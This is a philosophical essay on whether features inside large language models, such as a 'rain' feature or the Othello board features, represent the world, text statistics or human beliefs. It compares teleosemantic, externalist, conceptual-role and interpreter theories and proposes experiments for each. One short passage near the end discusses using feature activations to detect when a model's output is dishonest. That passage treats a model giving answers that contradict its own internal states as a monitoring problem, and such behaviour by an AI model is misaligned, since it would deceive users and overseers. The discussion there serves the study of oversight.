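It is not obvious that training is a form of selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce, while gradient training repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights that has no offspring. Neander's 1991 account ties functions to the fitness of ancestors, so it probably excludes training. But Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Nicholas Shea lets functions arise from learning and from the stabilization of successful behavior, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* relies on a similarly broad notion in its comparison with evolution. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses small language models as laboratory organisms for a theory of how selection shapes representations. Training does preserve some inner states and remove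 others because of their effects, which is the part of selection that a theory of content needs.

It is harder to say whether training favors a state for matching the facts or for matching the text. If every weather report in the training data had been false but worded exactly the same, every adjustment to the weights would have been the same, and so would the rain feature. This shows that training responded to the text and not to whether the text was true, even if the case is far-fetched, as a defender can object.

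The standard of success in next-token prediction can also conflict with the truth. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to "Sydney" as Australia's capital. The penalty is about 0.1 if the document names Canberra and about 3.0 if the writer makes the common mistake of naming Sydney. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for predicting writers' errors as well as their accurate statements. In the Othello data, predicting the text never conflicts with the truth, which makes the game a favorable case, unlike ordinary prose.

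### Statistics first, then beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws a sharper conclusion from the selection condition. It argues that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words occur together), and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand things, so it is not claiming that language models are incompetent.

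Work on simpler systems supports its view of pre-training. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyzes one algorithm for learning word embeddings with a theory that, like Millikan's, starts from the user of a representation. He concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear, and he classes them as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe a situation and direct a response, as a beaver's warning splash does.

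A content about general patterns of use suits an embedding, which is the same wherever its token occurs. It suits a feature in a later layer less well. The rain feature is active in one passage and inactive in the next, so its content should concern the passage, perhaps that words like "umbrella" are more likely here than usual. The label "co-occurrence statistics" fits the Othello features even less well, since the model chose legal moves in sequences that had never occurred in its training. This shows that contents about text can be more elaborate than a tally of neighboring words, but it doesn't show that the features have contents about the world.

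The claim about human beliefs is more damaging to the argument from fine-tuning. The formula for preference optimization depends on the world only through which answer the judges prefer. If the judges are right about 950 questions out of 1,000, the adjustments favor the true answer on those 950 and the answer the judges wrongly believe on the other 50. A state that tracked the facts perfectly would therefore do worse than one that tracked the judges' beliefs.

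Judges' mistakes could still average out. If different people make different mistakes, no single pattern of error is worth learning, and the state that best predicts their rankings will be close to one that tracks the facts. But training would teach the model any errors that most judges share as if they were facts. Some training does not rely on judges. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, the reward depends on how the code runs, not on anyone's beliefs about it. However, tests of this kind cover programs and calculations, not claims such as whether it rained in Bergen.

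A defender of worldly contents can also point out that developers ask judges which answer is more accurate, so a judge who prefers a false answer has made a mistake by the exercise's own standard. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the developers intended, and the theory was supposed to get its standard from selection.

### Functions that come from use

Some philosophers would welcome a role for intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes to replace functions that come from a system's history with what it calls deployment functions. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. A component of the chatbot has the function of doing whatever contributes to that, even if nobody knows the component exists. Roman builders, for example,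 wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and it lasted because of mineral plates that they could not have conceived of. On this proposal, forming the plates was still the minerals' function.

The abstract argues that researchers who study a model's features want to explain how it performs the tasks people now use it for, and care little about how training shaped it. Whether functions come from training or from current use can matter a great deal, as an example from *The Vector Grounding Problem* shows. An untrained model receives random weights that, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those of a fully trained model. The paper holds that the untrained model's states represent nothing, since no history has given them functions. Yet every experiment on the two models would give identical results, and anyone who deployed the untrained one to answer questions would immediately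 give it deployment functions.

Deployment functions may be enough for labeling features. But like the supermarket scanner's function, they rest on people's intentions, which is a drawback for Neander's purposes.

### Whether the theory transfers from organisms

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is a kind of selection and asks what test it applies. A frog whose detector fires when nothing is there goes hungry, so the world that the detector represents also tests it. Three things that go together in the frog are separate in a language model. Selection works through text, human raters set the standard of success, and success means producing appropriate language rather than surviving. In Cojocariu's view, teleosemantics always presupposed that a creature was already in contact with its surroundings, a condition nobody had to state because every animal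 met it.

To illustrate the lack of contact, he imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their own use of words changes quickly, since "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and storms bring dust. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote. He concludes that its states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

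The Mars case seems to be weaker evidence against teleosemantics than he supposes. If a frog is moved to a laboratory tank where the only small moving things are pellets, its detector will keep firing at them. Neander and Millikan both think the frog's state keeps its content, because that content depends on the past. Likewise, a model that gives Earth's weather on Mars may be wrong about its surroundings because its states have contents that suited Earth.

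Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers a way to describe what the Martian model does lack. He separates having content from having a live route by which new errors can be found and repaired. A text-trained model may inherit the effects of corrections that people made before training, which he calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires that a new discrepancy be able to change what the system now produces. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is true under the same conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that produces it because such numbers are typical of the genre, but an error would be discovered differently in each case. If that distinction holds, the settlers' model has poor means of correction, which leaves open what contents it has.

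Cojocariu's point about borrowed standards is also weaker than it looks. Breeders developed pointers, dogs that freeze facing a game bird, by keeping the dogs whose behavior suited hunters. The standard of success was the hunters', and dogs met it by being useful to them. Yet it would be strange to deny that a pointer's inner state is about birds while granting that a frog's is about flies. The pointer differs from the language model in that it smells the bird. So two of Cojocariu's three mismatches can occur without loss of content, and the remaining one is that selection works through text. His objection then depends on whether a system can respond to the world through text, as an eye responds to it through light.

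A follower of Neander also cannot accept his whole position. He holds that animals' basic contact with their surroundings involves no representational content, and that teleosemantics redescribes this contact from outside. If he is right, teleosemantics no more explains the toad than it explains the language model.

### What the limit provided

Neander's restriction to perception kept her ambitions modest, but it also let her base her methodological argument on an established science. Researchers who study language models also use the terms "information" and "representation", but Landau and Keren point out that in machine learning these words usually have an engineering sense that leaves open what fixes a state's content. An argument from scientific practice would therefore have much less support for language models.

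Her way of securing determinate contents is also lost, because the two conditions of *The Vector Grounding Problem* include nothing like her distality principle. A state that carries information about the rain also carries information about the report and the writer's belief, and training could have favored the state for carrying any of these. The paper says in a note that traditional worries about determinacy are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be fair where the choice of content makes no difference to the science. But this dispute is about whether the states represent statistics, beliefs or facts, and an account that leaves this undetermined doesn't answer the critics.

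The limit to perception also excluded cases that few people want to count as representation. Melatonin seems to satisfy both conditions and the added requirement of use, since the body uses its timing to regulate sleep. Without the limit, a theory must either accept that melatonin represents nightfall or find another way to exclude it. A commenter on the authors' blog post raised the similar case of controllers in ordinary machinery, whose internal states people also tune to produce successful behavior.

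### The rain feature before and after fine-tuning

Take the rain feature in a base model, and then in the same model after developers have tuned it for accuracy. The accounts give different verdicts on what it represents, and on whether it is mistaken when a correspondent reports rain on a dry day:

| Account | Base model | After tuning for accuracy | Is the tuned feature mistaken about a false report? |
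|---|---|---|---|
| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Probably nothing about the weather, since ordinary prose is not a rule-bound domain | The weather, if tuning favored the feature for carrying information about it | Yes |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Co-occurrence statistics | What people believe about the weather | Only if people don't believe the report |
| Cojocariu | Patterns in text about rain | Still patterns in text, which now satisfy raters who know rain | Not about the weather |

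The condition in the first row is hard to meet because judges can check that Bergen is a rainy city but seldom know whether it rained there on a particular morning. Accuracy tuning may therefore give a model functions that concern Bergen's climate but none that concern the day's weather, which the rain feature seemed to be about.

Tuning might also barely change the layers that produce the feature and alter only the later layers that use it. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write of states that persist through further training because they carry information that matters to success, so on their view persistence may be enough to give the feature a function. But persistence alone can't be enough, because training also leaves alone many states that do nothing for accuracy. Removing the feature would also have to make answers less accurate, so that training would tend to preserve it.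 Even then, on Neander's theory, which assigns functions to the producer, the unchanged layers would gain no new function, while on Millikan's the changed layers would gain one.

Suppose that developers do train the model on the hard cases. A prompt contains the correspondent's report of rain and a weather station's record of a dry day, and the judges prefer the answer that it probably didn't rain. The old feature is still active because the prompt contains the report, so the model needs some other state to register that the report is false. If tuning gives any state the function of tracking the weather, this new state is the better candidate, and the feature that researchers labeled "rain" would go on representing reports.

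Adding a camera or a robot body would not settle the matter either. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a system can have content about the world without images or a body, and that images and a body are not enough without the right history of training.

They have since raised the possibility that a model's contents, if it has any, may not line up with human concepts. Cappelen and Dever (2024) had already discussed AI systems with alien contents in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. The Othello model is a mild case, because researchers looked for black and white and found *mine* and *yours*, which people can understand once someone points it out. The rain feature might track whatever makes wet things likely to come up later in a passage, a category that includes showers, burst pipes, sad songs and plans for an April picnic, and that no English word covers. A researcher who turned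 the feature up and saw "umbrella" become more probable could still be wrong to call it a rain feature.

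## Theories of content that start from language or inference

Even if training never gave the rain feature the function of responding to rain or carrying information about it, the feature could still have content according to some theories. One group of theories starts from the meanings that words had before language models existed, and another starts from the inferences that link one state to others. If both fail, the feature may have only the content that researchers assign to it.

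### Words with a history

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod asks whether a language model is more like an ordinary speaker or like Hilary Putnam's ant, which happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls on a beach. The ant has not made a statement about Nero. Grindrod thinks we should use theories of linguistic meaning to answer this question, because a text-trained model processes only language.

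One such theory is Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to a thing because someone first gave the thing that name and later speakers picked it up from one another. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. They imagine that Luke reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats the claim. Although the claim is false and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, he has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through the article to the mathematician. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's own words may also refer to things.

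Chalmers accepts that a linguistic community can connect a system to the world in this way. He imagines two physically identical systems that handle only text, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, where a different chemical, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. The first system's word "water" refers to H₂O, and the second's refers to XYZ.

Gareth Evans's account of names requires more of the speaker. Each name has a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Evans called people who can meet the thing and add information "producers", and people who only draw on the stored information "consumers". Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model qualifies as a consumer because it has stored this information and can rephrase and expand on it. He cites tests in which models that had only been pre-trained were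 good at recognizing, for example, that "Barbara" names a person and "NHS" an organization. On this account, a model uses names meaningfully but depends on people who have encountered the things named.

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory of language, which doesn't require a speaker to have anything in mind. On her theory, people keep reproducing a word because speakers and hearers both benefit from the usual response to it. Producing that response is the word's function, and a particular use is meaningful if this function helps explain why the word occurred again. The ant's marks fail the test because they were a coincidence. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before also fails, since it captures very little of why people use words. Grindrod thinks that a language model passes, because training makes it sensitive to the reasons people had for using a word in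 one place and not another, though he concedes that it is sensitive to them in a very unhuman way.

In these theories, content depends mainly on language. Grindrod points out that a model would probably learn to predict a complex artificial language well even if the language's expressions meant nothing. The model's output would then be meaningless, even if its training and processing were just like those of a model that had learned English.

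### What a speaker has to intend

Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Without that condition, someone who named a dog after Castro would refer to the Cuban leader whenever they called the dog.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history cannot determine its reference without such intentions. He holds that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. H₂O played a part in the history of "water" on Earth and XYZ did not, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But this doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also present every time anyone used the word for water. Appealing to experts doesn't help, since chemists use "water" loosely when they want a warm bath for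 a reaction and strictly when they study isotopes.

A defender could reply that a model doesn't have to solve this problem. If English speakers have somehow settled on H₂O, the model's word could inherit that reference. But on Kripke's account, an intention passes the reference on. Ostertag agrees that a model's words would refer if the model could have such intentions, or if reference did not require deferring to a community, but he doubts that either condition holds.

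Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, extend the requirement to language in general. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determined its meaning even though her audience had a better interpretation. A model without intentions that produced the same sentence would not have said that either kind of bat was stuck. They add that intentions also determine which conventions a speaker is following, as with "boot", which can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada.

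Grindrod offers two replies. Following Emma Borg, he suggests that people may have needed intentions to set up a convention but may not need them every time they follow it. He also cites Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can determine what a word referred to, so if a model goes on to write that the bat flew away, it was writing about the mammal. The second reply is less convincing when the model stops after one sentence.

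Another possible reply is that the model's features play the role of an intention. If features for animals rather than sport led the model to write "bat", they would determine the word's meaning much as Sita's belief did. But they could do this only if they already had content. The output's meaning would then depend on the features' content, so the features could not get their content from the output's meaning.

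### From the word to the feature

Grindrod's conclusion applies only to the text a model produces. He thinks it implausible that pre-training alone gives content to a model's inner states. So "It is raining in Bergen" could be a meaningful sentence about Bergen even if the feature that led the model to write it represented nothing.

There are good reasons not to extend his theories to features. People learn words from each other and correct each other's use of them. Nobody learned the rain feature from anyone, and a second training run might use a different direction for the same job. Developers do copy whole models, so the feature has descendants of a sort. But Millikan's conventions exist between a speaker and a hearer, and nobody communicates with the feature. One could treat the earlier layers as the speaker and the later ones as the hearer, but that means returning to her general theory,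 which requires that the later layers' success depended on rain.

The rain feature also isn't tied to any one word. It activates on a line about getting soaked on the way to the market that doesn't contain the word "rain". A feature that responded only to the name "Bergen" would be a better candidate for inheriting a word's reference.

Chalmers is more willing to attribute content to inner states. He thinks that a system that can already think could begin to think about Obama after receiving sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii". The community would then supply content for its thoughts as well as its words. But he doesn't claim that language models think, so his argument shows only that their lack of senses would not prevent them from having such thoughts. He also expects a system without senses to have only a partial grasp of sensory concepts such as *red*. Its concept of rain might be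 partial too, since it would include the link with clouds but not the feeling of getting wet.

Rhee (2026, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*) accepts that models may inherit reference through language but finds this explanation incomplete because it doesn't show how the inherited reference guides a model's processing, for example when the model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which people converge on one thing. Training turns the traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations spread over many weights and activations. If Rhee is right, the rain feature is at most part of what refers to rain, and labeling features one at a time is the wrong way to assign reference.

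Appealing to history also doesn't distinguish between inner states that work differently. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", but one has linked "door" with "slams" and the other with "Benny". The two models have the same connection to past speakers. A theory of words can accept this, because a confused person can still use a word with its ordinary meaning, but it is a serious problem for a theory of features, which ought to assign different contents to the two links.

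### Content as a role among states

Conceptual-role theories hold that a state's content lies in its relations to other states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use postage stamps as an example. They suggest that stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, and people would still count them as stamps if they paid for them and used them to have letters delivered. So the concept seems to depend on its links with payment, letters and delivery, and not on any set of objects. Conceptual-role theories easily allow for thoughts about justice, or about a perpetual motion machine, which could not exist.

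On this view, a text-trained model has concepts like ours to the extent that its inner states relate to each other as ours do. Piantadosi and Hill hold that researchers have to examine those states to find out whether they do, because knowing the model's architecture, training data and objective is not enough. They think a model can learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produced them. They also cite a physics result in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a multidimensional system from a one-dimensional record of its behavior.

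Conceptual roles face the same problem as structural resemblance, since relations among states don't determine what the states refer to. Piantadosi and Hill's own example of a conceptual role is that a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a system has two states, *a* and *b*, and an operation ∗ that combines them as follows:

| ∗ | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
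| ***a*** | *a* | *b* |
| ***b*** | *b* | *b* |

In the table, the result of ∗ is *a* only when both inputs are *a*. So ∗ is AND if *a* is TRUE and *b* is FALSE, and OR if *a* is FALSE and *b* is TRUE. Every relation in the table is the same on both readings. We could choose between them if we knew that the system asserts whatever it marks as *a*, but that relation is outside the table. Chalmers's twins are a similar case for whole systems, since they have exactly the same inner relations but, on his view, refer to different liquids.

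Internalists, who hold that content depends only on what is inside a thinker, can accept this and deny that it matters much. Piantadosi and Hill come close to that position. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others. People had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition, and learning the composition enriched the concept. In the same way, they argue, Bender and Koller's octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Baggio and Murphy give an internalist answer to Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. According to Søgaard, they reject history as a general explanation of reference but seem to accept it for certain parts of speech.

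This reply works better for justice than for rain. Whether the rain feature is mistaken on a dry day in Bergen depends on the weather there, so the feature needs some connection with Bergen. Without one, a role allows a different kind of error, in which a state has a link that doesn't belong, as the rain feature would if it made "dry pavement" more probable. But if a state's role is all the links it has, the odd link belongs to an unusual concept and isn't a mistake. Joan's fox raised the same problem for theories that rely on causes. Piantadosi and Hill get a standard of correctness by comparing models' concepts with human ones, but that standard comes from people.

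Roles also change easily. Piantadosi and Hill accept that when credit cards became a new form of payment, the concept of a postage stamp changed slightly. If so, fine-tuning that altered a few of a model's links would slightly change the content of many features, and two models would almost never have exactly the same concept of rain. A defender can say that similar roles are enough for most purposes, since people's concepts differ too.

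### Five positions and a sixth

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a nontrivial sense.

Søgaard sorts the main views by two kinds of meaning, inferential semantics, which concerns relations among expressions, and referential semantics, which concerns their relation to the world. John Searle, like Bender and Koller, denies that language models have either. Søgaard suspects that people who say this mean to deny only reference, because models make inferences that they can't have memorized. He cites Piantadosi and Hill for the view that models have inferential semantics alone. Others think models also have reference, but disagree about its source. Some derive it from an inner structure that matches the world, the kind of match that Williams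 examines. Mandelkern and Linzen derive it from chains of communication. Søgaard groups Coelho Mollo and Millière with those who grant reference only to chatbots that have learned from human feedback.

Søgaard's main evidence that models have more than inferential semantics is that researchers have extracted a bilingual dictionary by aligning word embeddings from two languages without any sample translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only inferential relations. But the embeddings might align just because "rain" and "Regen" have similar relations to other words in English and German. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing strong reference, a relation to the world itself, from weak reference, a relation to some representation of the world, such as a set of images. The dictionary is evidence of weak reference at most, and a feature with only weak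 reference to rain could not misrepresent the weather.

Against the view that only chatbots have reference, Søgaard supposes that a base model already works so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The fine-tuned model and the original would then be identical, but only the fine-tuned one would refer to things, and their copies would differ in the same way. He finds this absurd. Someone who accepts Chalmers's twins may find it less so, since the twins are also identical and differ in content. But both twins refer to something, whereas only one of these models does. Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept a difference of that kind in the case of the untrained model that gets its weights by chance.

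Søgaard favors a sixth position, that inner structure and outside history both contribute to reference. He thinks structure is the more natural source for concepts such as colors, and communication for proper names. On this view, "Bergen" in *it is raining in Bergen* might get its content from a chain of speakers, and "raining" from the model's inner map of weather. This would fit the rain feature quite well, though it still requires a reason to think the map is of weather and not of how people write about weather.

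### Content that interpreters supply

According to Søgaard, Frances Egan objects to Nicholas Shea's version of the condition that a structural match must explain a system's success. She argues that what counts as a direct explanation depends on pragmatic considerations such as simplicity, which shouldn't determine content in a naturalistic theory. Someone could agree that explanation depends on these considerations and give up the naturalistic theory. The rain feature would then be about rain because researchers find it useful to treat it that way.

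Philosophers of science have also asked what maps and models represent. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that what a map represents depends on norms for its proper use, which its makers or an established practice can set. Ruyant rejects the view that a map represents whatever it resembles, because an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Ruyant also rejects the view that a map represents whatever its user intends, because then nobody could use a map wrongly, yet someone who tries to get around Brussels with a map of Lisbon has misused a map of Lisbon. On this approach, Ruyant argues, whole language models represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have defined, and conversing with a chatbot is taking part in a fiction.

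The same approach could apply to single features. Researchers might adopt the norm that a label is correct if it predicts which new passages will activate the feature and what changing the feature's value will do. A model would qualify simply by having patterns stable enough for such labels to work.

A critic can object that the interpreter view implies that brain states have no content either. Neuroscientists label place cells too, but rats found their way around before anyone labeled them. An advocate could reply that place cells matter to the rat, which gets lost if they fail, whereas an error in a model's rain feature matters only to the model's users. This reply may be right, but it assumes that a rat's states have functions that don't depend on anyone's interests. So anyone who applies the interpreter view to language models but not to animals still needs something like Neander's theory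 for animals.

On this view, interpretability research could keep its measurements and experiments. Replacing the Texas features with California ones would still make a model answer "Sacramento". Feature labels could also remain informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that have no meaning, and people could gain them from meaningless features too.

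If a model's activations had no content, researchers could no longer describe them as true or false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes reading the board from the Othello model's activations were wrong about 1.7% of the time. If the activations have content, each error means that either the model had the square wrong or the probe misread a correct state. If they don't, only a convention adopted by researchers could determine which went wrong. The paper argues that both a model's activations and its text can be true or false.

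The loss would matter most to someone trying to detect dishonesty. Suppose a model outputs "It is dry in Bergen" while its rain feature is active. Researchers could still report that this combination usually accompanies false answers, which might be enough for a practical monitor. But they could not say that the output contradicted what the model represented.

### Verdicts on the rain feature

The table includes what theories that rely on structure or training imply. Some of the experiments would be evidence for one row over another, while others only create a case for which two theories have different implications.

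| Theory | What the rain feature represents | What would be an error | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only output words have meaning (Grindrod) | Nothing, though the word "rain" in the output means rain | A false sentence in the output | Turn the feature off. If the model can still use and explain the word "rain", the feature is probably not its concept of rain, which also counts against the next row. |
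| Words pass content on to thoughts (Chalmers) | Rain in the named town, if the feature is part of a thought | The feature is active when the town is dry | No experiment on the model can separate this from conceptual role, because identical twins could refer to different liquids. |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | A place among states for clouds, umbrellas and wet streets | A link that people with the concept would reject | Edit the later layers so that the feature promotes "sunscreen". Its role changes but its training history doesn't, so this theory and accuracy tuning disagree. |
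| Structural correspondence (Williams) | Weather or the use of weather words, depending on which match the model exploits | A state in the wrong place, such as drizzle beyond downpour | Shift the states toward the structure of weather, then toward that of word use. A larger gain from the first counts against word patterns. |
| Accuracy tuning (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | The weather, if tuning favored the feature for information about it | The feature is active at a false report | Add a weather station's record of a dry day. If the feature stays fully active, it probably tracks reports or words and not the weather. |
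| Word patterns from pre-training (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | Which words tend to occur together | The feature is active where rain words are no likelier than usual | Use a story in which it is clearly raining but the characters are forbidden to mention the weather. An active feature counts against this row. |
| Interpreters supply the content (Ruyant's norms, applied to features) | Whatever the norms for labeling make it represent, which for now is rain | A reading that is false by those norms | None, because this view is compatible with every result above. |
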